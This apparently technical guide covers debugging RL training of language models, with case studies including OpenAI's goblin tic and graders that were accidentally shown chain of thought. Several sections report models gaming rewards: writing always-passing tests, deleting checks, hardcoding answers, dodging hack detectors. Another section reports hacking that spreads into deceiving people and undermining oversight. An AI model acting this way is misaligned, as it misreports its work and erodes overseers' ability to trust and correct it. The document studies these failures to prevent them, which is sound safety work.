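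GRPO has no value network, so the first two probes don't apply to it directly. A constant reward is still a useful test, because every answer in a group then has an advantage of zero. With the KL penalty off, the policy shouldn't change. If it does, something other than the reward is moving the parameters. The choice probe works unchanged. In a group of four with two answers of each kind, the advantages should be +1 and −1.

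AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* adapts the idea to language models. In the simplest task, the model has to output a fixed digit. In the next, the prompt contains a 1, 2 or 3, and the correct answers are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. A policy that ignores the prompt can be right only about a third of the time, so a success rate stuck near 33% suggests that the prompt isn't influencing the output. The later tasks use multi-digit arithmetic and then navigation over several turns. PyTorch's checklist similarly recommends testing other agents on a few toy problems, such as grid worlds, where the engineer knows the best possible return.

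Code that passes every probe on one machine may still fail on the distributed system that will run the real job, so a team should run the probes again on the full system. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual design for such systems can have reproducibility problems even when the hyperparameters are the same.

### Finding a fault when each run takes hours

Probes shorten the search, but some faults appear only in the full task. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes one such search. Rahtz was rebuilding a system that trains a policy using a *reward predictor*, a reward model learned from people's comparisons of video clips. He finished the basic code, but the training runs failed, and he needed a couple of months to find out why.

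The observations went into two training loops, one for the policy and one for the reward predictor. He had forgotten to normalise them (put the pixel values on a standard scale) in the second loop. He had also normalised the rewards incorrectly. The predictor's accuracy, the most obvious measurement, looked fine throughout, which suggested that the fault was elsewhere. He could have found the reward fault sooner by looking closely at the predicted rewards.

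Rahtz found the clue in a simple test environment, where training worked much better if the network saw the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. He asked why the change helped so much instead of just keeping it, and realised that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero. That pointed to normalisation. In another case, he ignored a slow decline in frames per second and missed a multithreading bug for several months. He advises treating any unexplained result as evidence and following it up, even if it looks like an improvement.

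Correctly fixing a bug can make results worse, so a drop in performance after a fix is weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. In one implementation, the reward predictor processed each pair of clips with two identical copies of a network and used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The code switched off different units in the two copies, so it treated the clips differently. Fixing this stopped training from working at all, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same.

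When a test takes seconds, trying the first idea that comes to mind is often faster than thinking about it. Rahtz kept that habit with runs of around ten hours and found that it could use up a week without solving anything. He became more productive when he spent longer listing possible causes, and started a run only once he knew which result would distinguish between them. At one point, he spent several days thinking without starting any runs. He also kept a detailed log with four parts:

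- the output he was working on;
- his current hypotheses and plans;
- the runs in progress, each with the question it was meant to answer;
- the results, sorted by type of run.

Before each run, he asked how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined the failure, fixed whatever cause came to mind and asked again. He also recommends logging many measurements, and found that the policy's entropy was a much more sensitive sign of whether training was making progress than the reward per episode.

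Late in the project, Rahtz reran a job that had once succeeded, with the same settings, and only one of three copies worked. At that success rate, a change that does nothing appears to fix the problem in one run out of three, and three runs in a row fail 30% of the time even if nothing is wrong. Comparing one run before a change with one run after it is therefore almost useless for diagnosis. Repeats take a lot of processor time, 480 hours for three copies of a ten-hour run on the game Pong.

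The project took eight months instead of the three he had planned. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He worked alone, with a budget of hundreds of dollars, so these figures don't apply to a large team. A large team has more reason to think before running an experiment, because each run costs far more.

### An environment that changed with the date

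In 2024, Bartłomiej Cupiał described on X how a full moon had lowered the score of a neural network he was working on, which plays NetHack, a dungeon game displayed as text. The agent had regularly scored about 5,000 points, then suddenly scored about 3,000. The drop looked like a fault in the training or evaluation code, but going back to earlier code and earlier software didn't restore the score. Another researcher then suggested the full moon as the cause.

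NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock and changes some of its rules with the phase of the moon. NetHackWiki's *Time* explains that the game divides the month into eight phases of three or four days and checks the date only when a player starts a game or restores a saved one. Reverting to last week's code couldn't help because each new game still read the current date. Presumably the agent had seen few games under a full moon and handled them badly.

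The environment test from the table would have ruled out training as the cause, because a saved checkpoint with a known score of 5,000 would also have dropped to about 3,000 that day. The next step is to list everything the environment reads from outside its own code, such as the clock, random seeds, downloaded packages and remote services, and to restore these one at a time. Setting only the clock back to a date with a good score would have confirmed or ruled out the moon in a single evaluation. Recording these inputs for every run also helps, since a fault that lasts three or four days can disappear before anyone finds it.

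The code that passes observations to the policy is another possible cause. PyTorch warns about flipping images, a standard way to get more training data for image recognition. If a robot has to turn left towards a door, flipping the image puts the door on the right, so "left" becomes the wrong action.

### Comparing rollouts of the same task

If the environment and the learning code pass their tests, the next question is whether the reward favours the odd behaviour. In a *matched comparison*, the team takes the rollouts for one task, splits them into those that have the suspect feature and those that lack it, and subtracts the average rewards. It then averages this difference over all $N$ tasks that have both kinds of rollout:

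$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar r_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_i^{\,\text{without}}\right).$$

Here is an invented example. A policy has started to end many answers with a proverb. The team has eight answers to each of two tasks, an easy one and a hard one:

| Task | Answers with a proverb | Mean reward | Answers without | Mean reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
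| Hard | 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Both pooled | 8 | 0.525 | 8 | 0.675 | −0.15 |

Within each task, answers with a proverb score 0.10 higher than answers without one, so $\Delta = +0.10$. Pooling the tasks makes proverbs appear to lower the score, because the policy uses most of its proverbs on the hard task, where every answer scores low.

The comparison within a task is also the one that matters for training. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, so the advantage reflects differences between answers to the same task but not differences in difficulty between tasks. In the example, training therefore pushes the policy to use the proverb on both tasks, even though the proverb appears mostly in low-scoring answers.

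A single task is weak evidence. If rewards within a task have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the mean reward of two answers and that of six others has a standard error of 0.16. Averaging over 100 similar tasks reduces the standard error to 0.016, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.10 clearly. The team should run the comparison separately for each reward term, because a preference in one term may not show in the total.

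Matching removes differences between tasks but not between answers. Perhaps the policy tends to add proverbs to longer answers, and the grader is rewarding the length. Deleting the proverbs and regrading the answers, one of the first checks listed earlier, tests this. If the scores fall by about 0.10, the grader is responding to the proverbs.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used a matched comparison to identify the main suspected cause of a verbal tic. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins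 and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included in the check.

The count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This established that the habit was real and roughly when it had grown, but not what caused it. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier. The rate did not seem alarming at the time, and the main investigation began only after GPT-5.4, when OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase.

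OpenAI then looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality had a standing instruction to use playful language and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had just picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

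This narrowed the search but didn't yet show that the reward was the cause, since an instruction to be playful could produce goblins even if nothing was wrong with the training. Goblins became more common from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training that teaches models to follow such personality instructions.

To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to favor outputs that mentioned the creatures, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

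If the words made no difference to the score, about half the datasets should have shown a positive difference by chance. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. Even then, if the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce at least 16 only about 1% of the time, so the preference is probably real. Its size is unknown because OpenAI published the share of datasets with a positive difference but not the average difference in reward. The comparison also can't show whether the reward was higher because of the creature words themselves or because of a playful style that often came with them. This matters little for training, because outputs with goblins received more reward either way.

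This reward never applied outside the Nerdy personality, yet a third of the mentions came from there. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the rewarded condition to the others.

The conclusion is plausible but remains an inference, because anything else in training that made creature words more likely everywhere would also have raised both rates together. The direct test would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and check whether mentions of goblins still spread, but OpenAI doesn't report such an ablation.

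It proposes a second route, through reused data. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Some of these rollouts then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The data could therefore have carried the tic into GPT-5.5, but the search does not show how much of it came from there.

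The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI classed as tics too. But OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which a simple word count could not have shown.

Later events fit the idea of transfer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, used the words less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy instruction. So the instruction accounted for only part of the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause and cleaned the affected data, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

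### Graders that received the wrong text

Unlike the goblins, a fault in what a grader reads may produce no visible symptom. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that some of the language models used as graders in training recent models had received the policy's *chain of thought*, which they were not meant to score. The chain of thought is the reasoning the policy writes before giving an answer. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, had seen an early draft of OpenAI's report and discussed it with OpenAI's staff.

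OpenAI wants to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward because the reasoning is useful for supervision. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs. If a grader penalizes reasoning that mentions a bad intention, the policy may learn to stop mentioning the intention without giving it up.

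OpenAI found the fault by building a system that automatically detects when graders have access to the reasoning, then scanning past training runs with it. A simple detector would put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. The same type of fault went unnoticed for a long time at Anthropic. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

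After finding the cause, OpenAI tested whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders that could see it agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI then scored how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the trained models' reasoning. This score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

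Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the fault is unlikely to have done much damage, but questions whether these measurements could detect a small or rare effect. Two graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of answers. A further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to see, and in a very large run it might change the policy.

The review describes a hypothetical case in which the policy mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The policy could learn to omit such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitoring score would not change. Since the grader scored 1.5% of rollouts, the penalty would apply to 15 rollouts in a million. (The review gives the figure as 150 in a million, which would correspond to 1% of the affected rollouts.) In a run of 80 million rollouts,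 that is still 1,200 penalties for the same kind of remark. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately rewarded or penalised features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the reasoning did not change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but doubts that the result extends to rare statements about goals, which might respond to training at a different speed. Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the fault would otherwise have caused, and that there is a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed such statements.

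Redwood suggests that a more informative measurement is the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If the difference is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.4, access to the reasoning shifts the average reward by 0.5% of a standard deviation. An average over all rollouts could still hide rare cases where the reasoning changes the reward substantially. To test for these, a team could write reasoning that mentions a harmful goal, attach it to ordinary answers, and grade each answer with and without the reasoning.

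## Repairing the reward and resuming training

Once a team knows the cause of the fault, it has to decide how to change the reward and where to resume training. A corrected reward stops reinforcing the bad behaviour, but the policy may keep producing it for some time.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grader | the fault follows a clear rule, such as a parser that misreads a symbol | the new grader rejects more honest attempts |
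| Remove the reward term | the term adds little, or another term already covers it | the policy loses something useful that the term taught |
| Drop the affected tasks | only some tasks have faulty tests | the policy loses practice in a subject or at a level of difficulty |
| Penalise the behaviour | a detector can recognise the hack but nobody can fix the grader | the policy moves to hacks that the detector misses |

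Correcting the grader is usually the best option, because every form of the exploit that the correction covers then earns nothing. Removing a reward term changes the balance between the remaining terms, so the team should rerun its scripted policies afterwards. Dropping the faulty tasks is quick, but it also changes the curriculum if most of them are hard.

A penalty for detected hacks needs only a detector, but it can make training reinforce undetected hacks more strongly. Suppose a group of four answers contains one detected hack, one undetected hack and two honest failures. Without a penalty, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives each hack an advantage of +1. If the team subtracts 2 from the detected hack's reward, the rewards become −1, 1, 0 and 0, and the undetected hack's advantage rises to +1.41.

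*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in an environment from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns its solution and the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The researchers' detector caught only the tests that always pass.

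Qwen3-8B learned to write such tests in most attempts when there was no penalty. With a penalty, it stopped writing them but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A team that compared the baseline models only on recorded reward and the number of detected hacks would have picked a penalised model that cheated in 28% of attempts.

In six smaller environments, discarding the detected attempts instead of penalising them had the same result. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties fail in this way, so the experiments don't show how often they do so in practice.

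### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector to decide which parameters to update, leaving the reward unchanged. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. The team freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, called the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*.
2. The policy produces its rollouts with both adapters switched on.
3. A rollout that the detector flags updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Every other rollout updates both.
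4. Alongside the main training, the policy practises separate "anchor" tasks with only the retain adapter on, so that it learns to work without the other one.
5. After training, the team deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling makes up for updating only half of the new parameters. Without it, the policy would learn detected hacks more slowly than other behaviour, so the detector would act as a mild penalty.

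The method also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group mean. Suppose a group has one flagged hack, one honest success and two failures, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean of the three unflagged rewards is 0.33, and the standard deviation of all four is 0.5. The honest success gets an advantage of +1.33 and each failure gets −0.67, so the three advantages sum to zero. With the ordinary mean of 0.5, the three rollouts that train the retain adapter would have advantages of +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1.

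In Countdown-Code, the policy with both adapters cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter cut this to 1.6%, below the 4.7% rate before reinforcement learning. When cheating was impossible, the resulting policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. A control run that updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the routing contributed to the reduction.

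The hacks that the detector couldn't identify never became common, even with both adapters on. One likely reason is that the policy was already earning full reward from the detected hack and had little to gain from finding another. Penalizing the detected hack removes that easy reward and so encourages the policy to search for other hacks.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate records from Terminal Wrench. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model did so on none of 99 test tasks. The untrained model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on honest records. Without that prompt, most methods, including several simpler ones, kept the cheating rate below about 5%, so the benefit in ordinary use is unclear. The researchers did only one training run for each method.

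The method has several weaknesses:

- If the policy with both adapters cheats on every attempt, no honest successes remain for the retain adapter to learn from.
- Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter, and deleting it removes them. In the smaller environments, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did.
- What the forget adapter learns from detected hacks has to carry over to the others. In one small environment, swapping which hacks the detector could see left a policy that cheated about 60% of the time.
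- Without anchor tasks, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six small environments.

The reinforcement-learning experiments used simple rule-based detectors and tasks with a single response, so they don't show how the method works with a language-model judge or in long agent tasks. Because the adapters must be in place while the policy is learning the hack, the method is best suited to training that resumes from an earlier checkpoint.

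### Rubric dropout

Another approach changes the reward at every step, so that no single weakness pays reliably. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly remove some of a rubric's criteria before calculating each reward. If $s_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion stays in and 0 if it drops out, the reward is

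$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, and evaluations use the full rubric. If a policy has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a stock template, a 50% dropout rate means the template earns credit in only about half of the steps.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions. The table shows the average score Claude gave, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

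| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on science are fairly large, but those on medicine may be noise. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated the medical run with the 4B model and 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. A dropout rate of 60%, which they tried only on medicine with the 8B model, did worse than no dropout.

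Dropout also slows the decline in quality but doesn't prevent it. On science, the 8B model's score peaked near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with 50% dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout, so stopping there would have helped more than dropout did. Dropout is most useful when a team can't run the stronger judge often enough to find the peak.

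Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because independent dropout at 50% removes both criteria in a pair only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the reported comparisons, but the largest gain came from the second of two pairs of runs, and block dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the first.

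Dropout can limit the damage from small, scattered faults, but a known fault still needs its own correction. No form of dropout can add a criterion missing from the rubric.

### Re-scoring saved rollouts

Before resuming training, the team can regrade saved rollouts with the corrected reward to find which past rewards were wrong and when the errors became common. If the corrected reward rejects 0.5% of the rollouts originally accepted at step 200, 2% at step 250 and 15% at step 300, the behavior that earned the wrong rewards probably began to spread between steps 200 and 250.

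Re-scoring has to cover whole groups, because changing one reward changes every advantage in the group. If a grader accepted two of four answers and one of them was a hack, both accepted answers had an advantage of +1. With the correct rewards, the hack gets −0.58 and the honest answer gets +1.73, so the old grader had also given the honest answer too little credit.

Testing a change to the reward takes much less computation if the log contains the individual verdicts as well as the total. Yang, Guo and colleagues had their judge grade every criterion in a single call, so they could test different dropout patterns on the saved verdicts without retraining.

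However, re-scored rollouts are poor training data for the current policy. In small runs, Berner and colleagues found that training on data only about eight parameter versions (a matter of minutes) old slowed learning significantly. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Saved rollouts also can't reveal weaknesses in the new grader that the old policy was never rewarded for exploiting.

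### Continue, go back or start again

Whether to return to an earlier checkpoint depends mainly on when the reward hacking began, how much of the policy's behaviour it has affected, and how much compute going back would waste.

**Training can continue from the current checkpoint** if the fault is recent or narrow. OpenAI Five's penalty for reaching level 25, for instance, concerned a single event in a long game. The policy must still succeed without cheating in enough attempts to learn from the corrected reward. If it cheats in 30% of attempts and solves 40% of the rest, its pass rate after the correction is 28%, and nearly every group of sixteen attempts contains a success. If it cheats in 99% of attempts, the pass rate is 0.4%, and only 6% of groups contain a success.

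Training should **return to an earlier checkpoint** if the hack has become dominant or the true reward has fallen. The checkpoint should come from before the earliest plausible onset of the hack, because the policy was drifting towards it before anyone could measure the drift. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower at step 600. Going back to step 240 would discard 60% of the run's steps but give a better policy. It would probably also restore some variety, since late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

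Restarting training makes sense if the fault was present from the beginning or entered before reinforcement learning. In the Countdown-Code experiments, supervised fine-tuning had already produced a policy that cheated in 4.7% of attempts. Restarting only reinforcement learning would leave that tendency in place, so a team would also have to clean the fine-tuning data and repeat the fine-tuning.

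The team can easily calculate how much training it would repeat by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but not how much more training the current agent would need to unlearn a habit. If the choice is close, the team can train briefly from both checkpoints with the corrected reward and compare the results on a measure independent of that reward.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A policy trained on a faulty reward may learn more than how to exploit it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, in which Anthropic researchers trained models on coding environments with known loopholes and gave them hints about the loopholes in the prompt. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding, such as by deceiving people and undermining oversight.

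The researchers tested several remedies. The most reliable was *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training prompt to describe the hack as acceptable. The models still cheated during training but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model trained to do something forbidden learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, whereas a model with permission learns only to follow an unusual instruction.

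Jose and Stastny, who work with Redwood Research, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Misbehaviour on their evaluations rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with the permissive prompt scored about the same as those that never cheated. However, they cite another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

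They also tried preparing a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding faults. The model then described hacking favourably, but after it learned to hack the reward, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without this preparation. A model's stated attitude to hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how hacking will generalise.

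Changing the prompt doesn't repair the reward. In *Countdown-Code*, models that received a description of the loophole during training exploited it nearly 100% of the time, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the description. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation left some hacking when every task had a loophole, but worked as well as GRAFT when only half did. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes inoculation's protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as partial. It also notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

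The instructions in the training prompt have to be about the hack. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that unrelated instructions worked much worse in supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

These results favour returning to an earlier checkpoint over continuing from the latest one when the model has been hacking the reward for a long time. The corrected reward removes the incentive to cheat on the training tasks, but it may not change behaviour that those tasks never test.

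### Surgery and Rerun

Sometimes a repair also changes what the network receives or how large it is. OpenAI Five's designers used surgery for such changes. In the simplest case, where the observations and actions stay the same, the new network $\hat\pi$ must give the same action probabilities as the old one, $\pi$, for every observation $o$:

$$\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for all } o.$$

Suppose a layer computes $z = 2y_1 + 3y_2$, and the team adds a third unit, $y_3$. The new unit gets random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero, so $z$ doesn't change whatever the value of $y_3$. Training can then adjust the outgoing weight if the new unit is useful. For a new observation, such as a timer, the team set the weights on the new input to zero.

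An exact match wasn't always possible. When Berner and colleagues doubled the size of the network's recurrent memory, they gave the new weights small random values, at the largest scale that didn't noticeably reduce the agent's skill. They couldn't remove most parts of the network without changing its behaviour, so they kept the inputs for obsolete observations and set them to constants.

After surgery, the team kept the learning rate at zero for several hours. This gave the optimiser's running averages time to adjust and let the mix of games settle. They also had to convert the stored past opponents correctly, since an error would have weakened those opponents permanently.

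Changing only the reward leaves the policy's outputs unchanged, so the condition holds automatically. But the value network still predicts the old reward, so a team using PPO can train that network alone for a while before resuming policy updates.

OpenAI Five went through more than twenty surgeries in ten months. The team checked whether surgery had been worthwhile by training another agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. The figures below count only the compute used to update the network, in petaflop/s-days (a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second).

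| Run | Duration | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, up to the world-champion match | about 10 months | 770 ± 50 |
| Rerun | about 2 months | 150 ± 5 |

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five after training with about a fifth as much compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it.

The team still had good reason not to restart after every change. Twenty runs the size of Rerun would have taken about 3,000 petaflop/s-days and 40 months, and Rerun itself depended on settings and code that the team had worked out during the long run. But the original agent had levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, so repeated surgery may have permanently limited its skill. The two runs differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to surgery alone.

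A sensible policy is to patch while the reward and environment are still changing, then train once from scratch when they have settled. For a project like OpenAI Five, that final run would add about 20% to the compute, but it would remove any habits left over from earlier versions of the reward, although Rerun wasn't a specific test for those.

### Acceptance checks

Early in the resumed run, the team should confirm that the checkpoint loaded correctly. When Yang, Guo and colleagues resumed their 8B runs, the stronger judge's scores were within 0.7 points of the originals. A larger gap would suggest a fault in loading the model or in the evaluation.

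The team then keeps saved examples of the old exploit as a permanent regression test. The new grader should reject them and accept honest solutions to the same tasks. The team should also let the new policy attempt the tasks on which the old one cheated. If it makes 300 independent attempts without using the exploit, its true exploit rate on those tasks is probably below 1%.

The true reward should recover on a fixed sample of prompts, as measured by a grader that was not used in training. The right comparison is the best checkpoint from before the hacking began, because the last hacked checkpoint is too easy to beat. A two-point improvement on a sample of 400 prompts is weak evidence of recovery.

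To look for a substitute hack, the team needs a method other than the detector used in the repair, because the policy may have learned to avoid that detector. The team can repeat the adversarial check from before training, read the highest-scoring rollouts and test other environments. Ward and colleagues' penalised policy wrote the expected test answers directly into its code in 29% of attempts at a separate set of programming problems, compared with 9% for the starting model. Those problems weren't in the reinforcement-learning run, so the behaviour would not have appeared in that run's logs.

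Finally, the team has to clean any rollouts it reuses as training data, as OpenAI did by filtering creature words from its fine-tuning examples. Partial cleaning may leave most of the problem. In the Terminal Wrench experiment, 44% of the records that remained after every labelled hack was removed still contained hacks. The search should therefore cover every known form of the exploit, and people should read a random sample of what the filter keeps.
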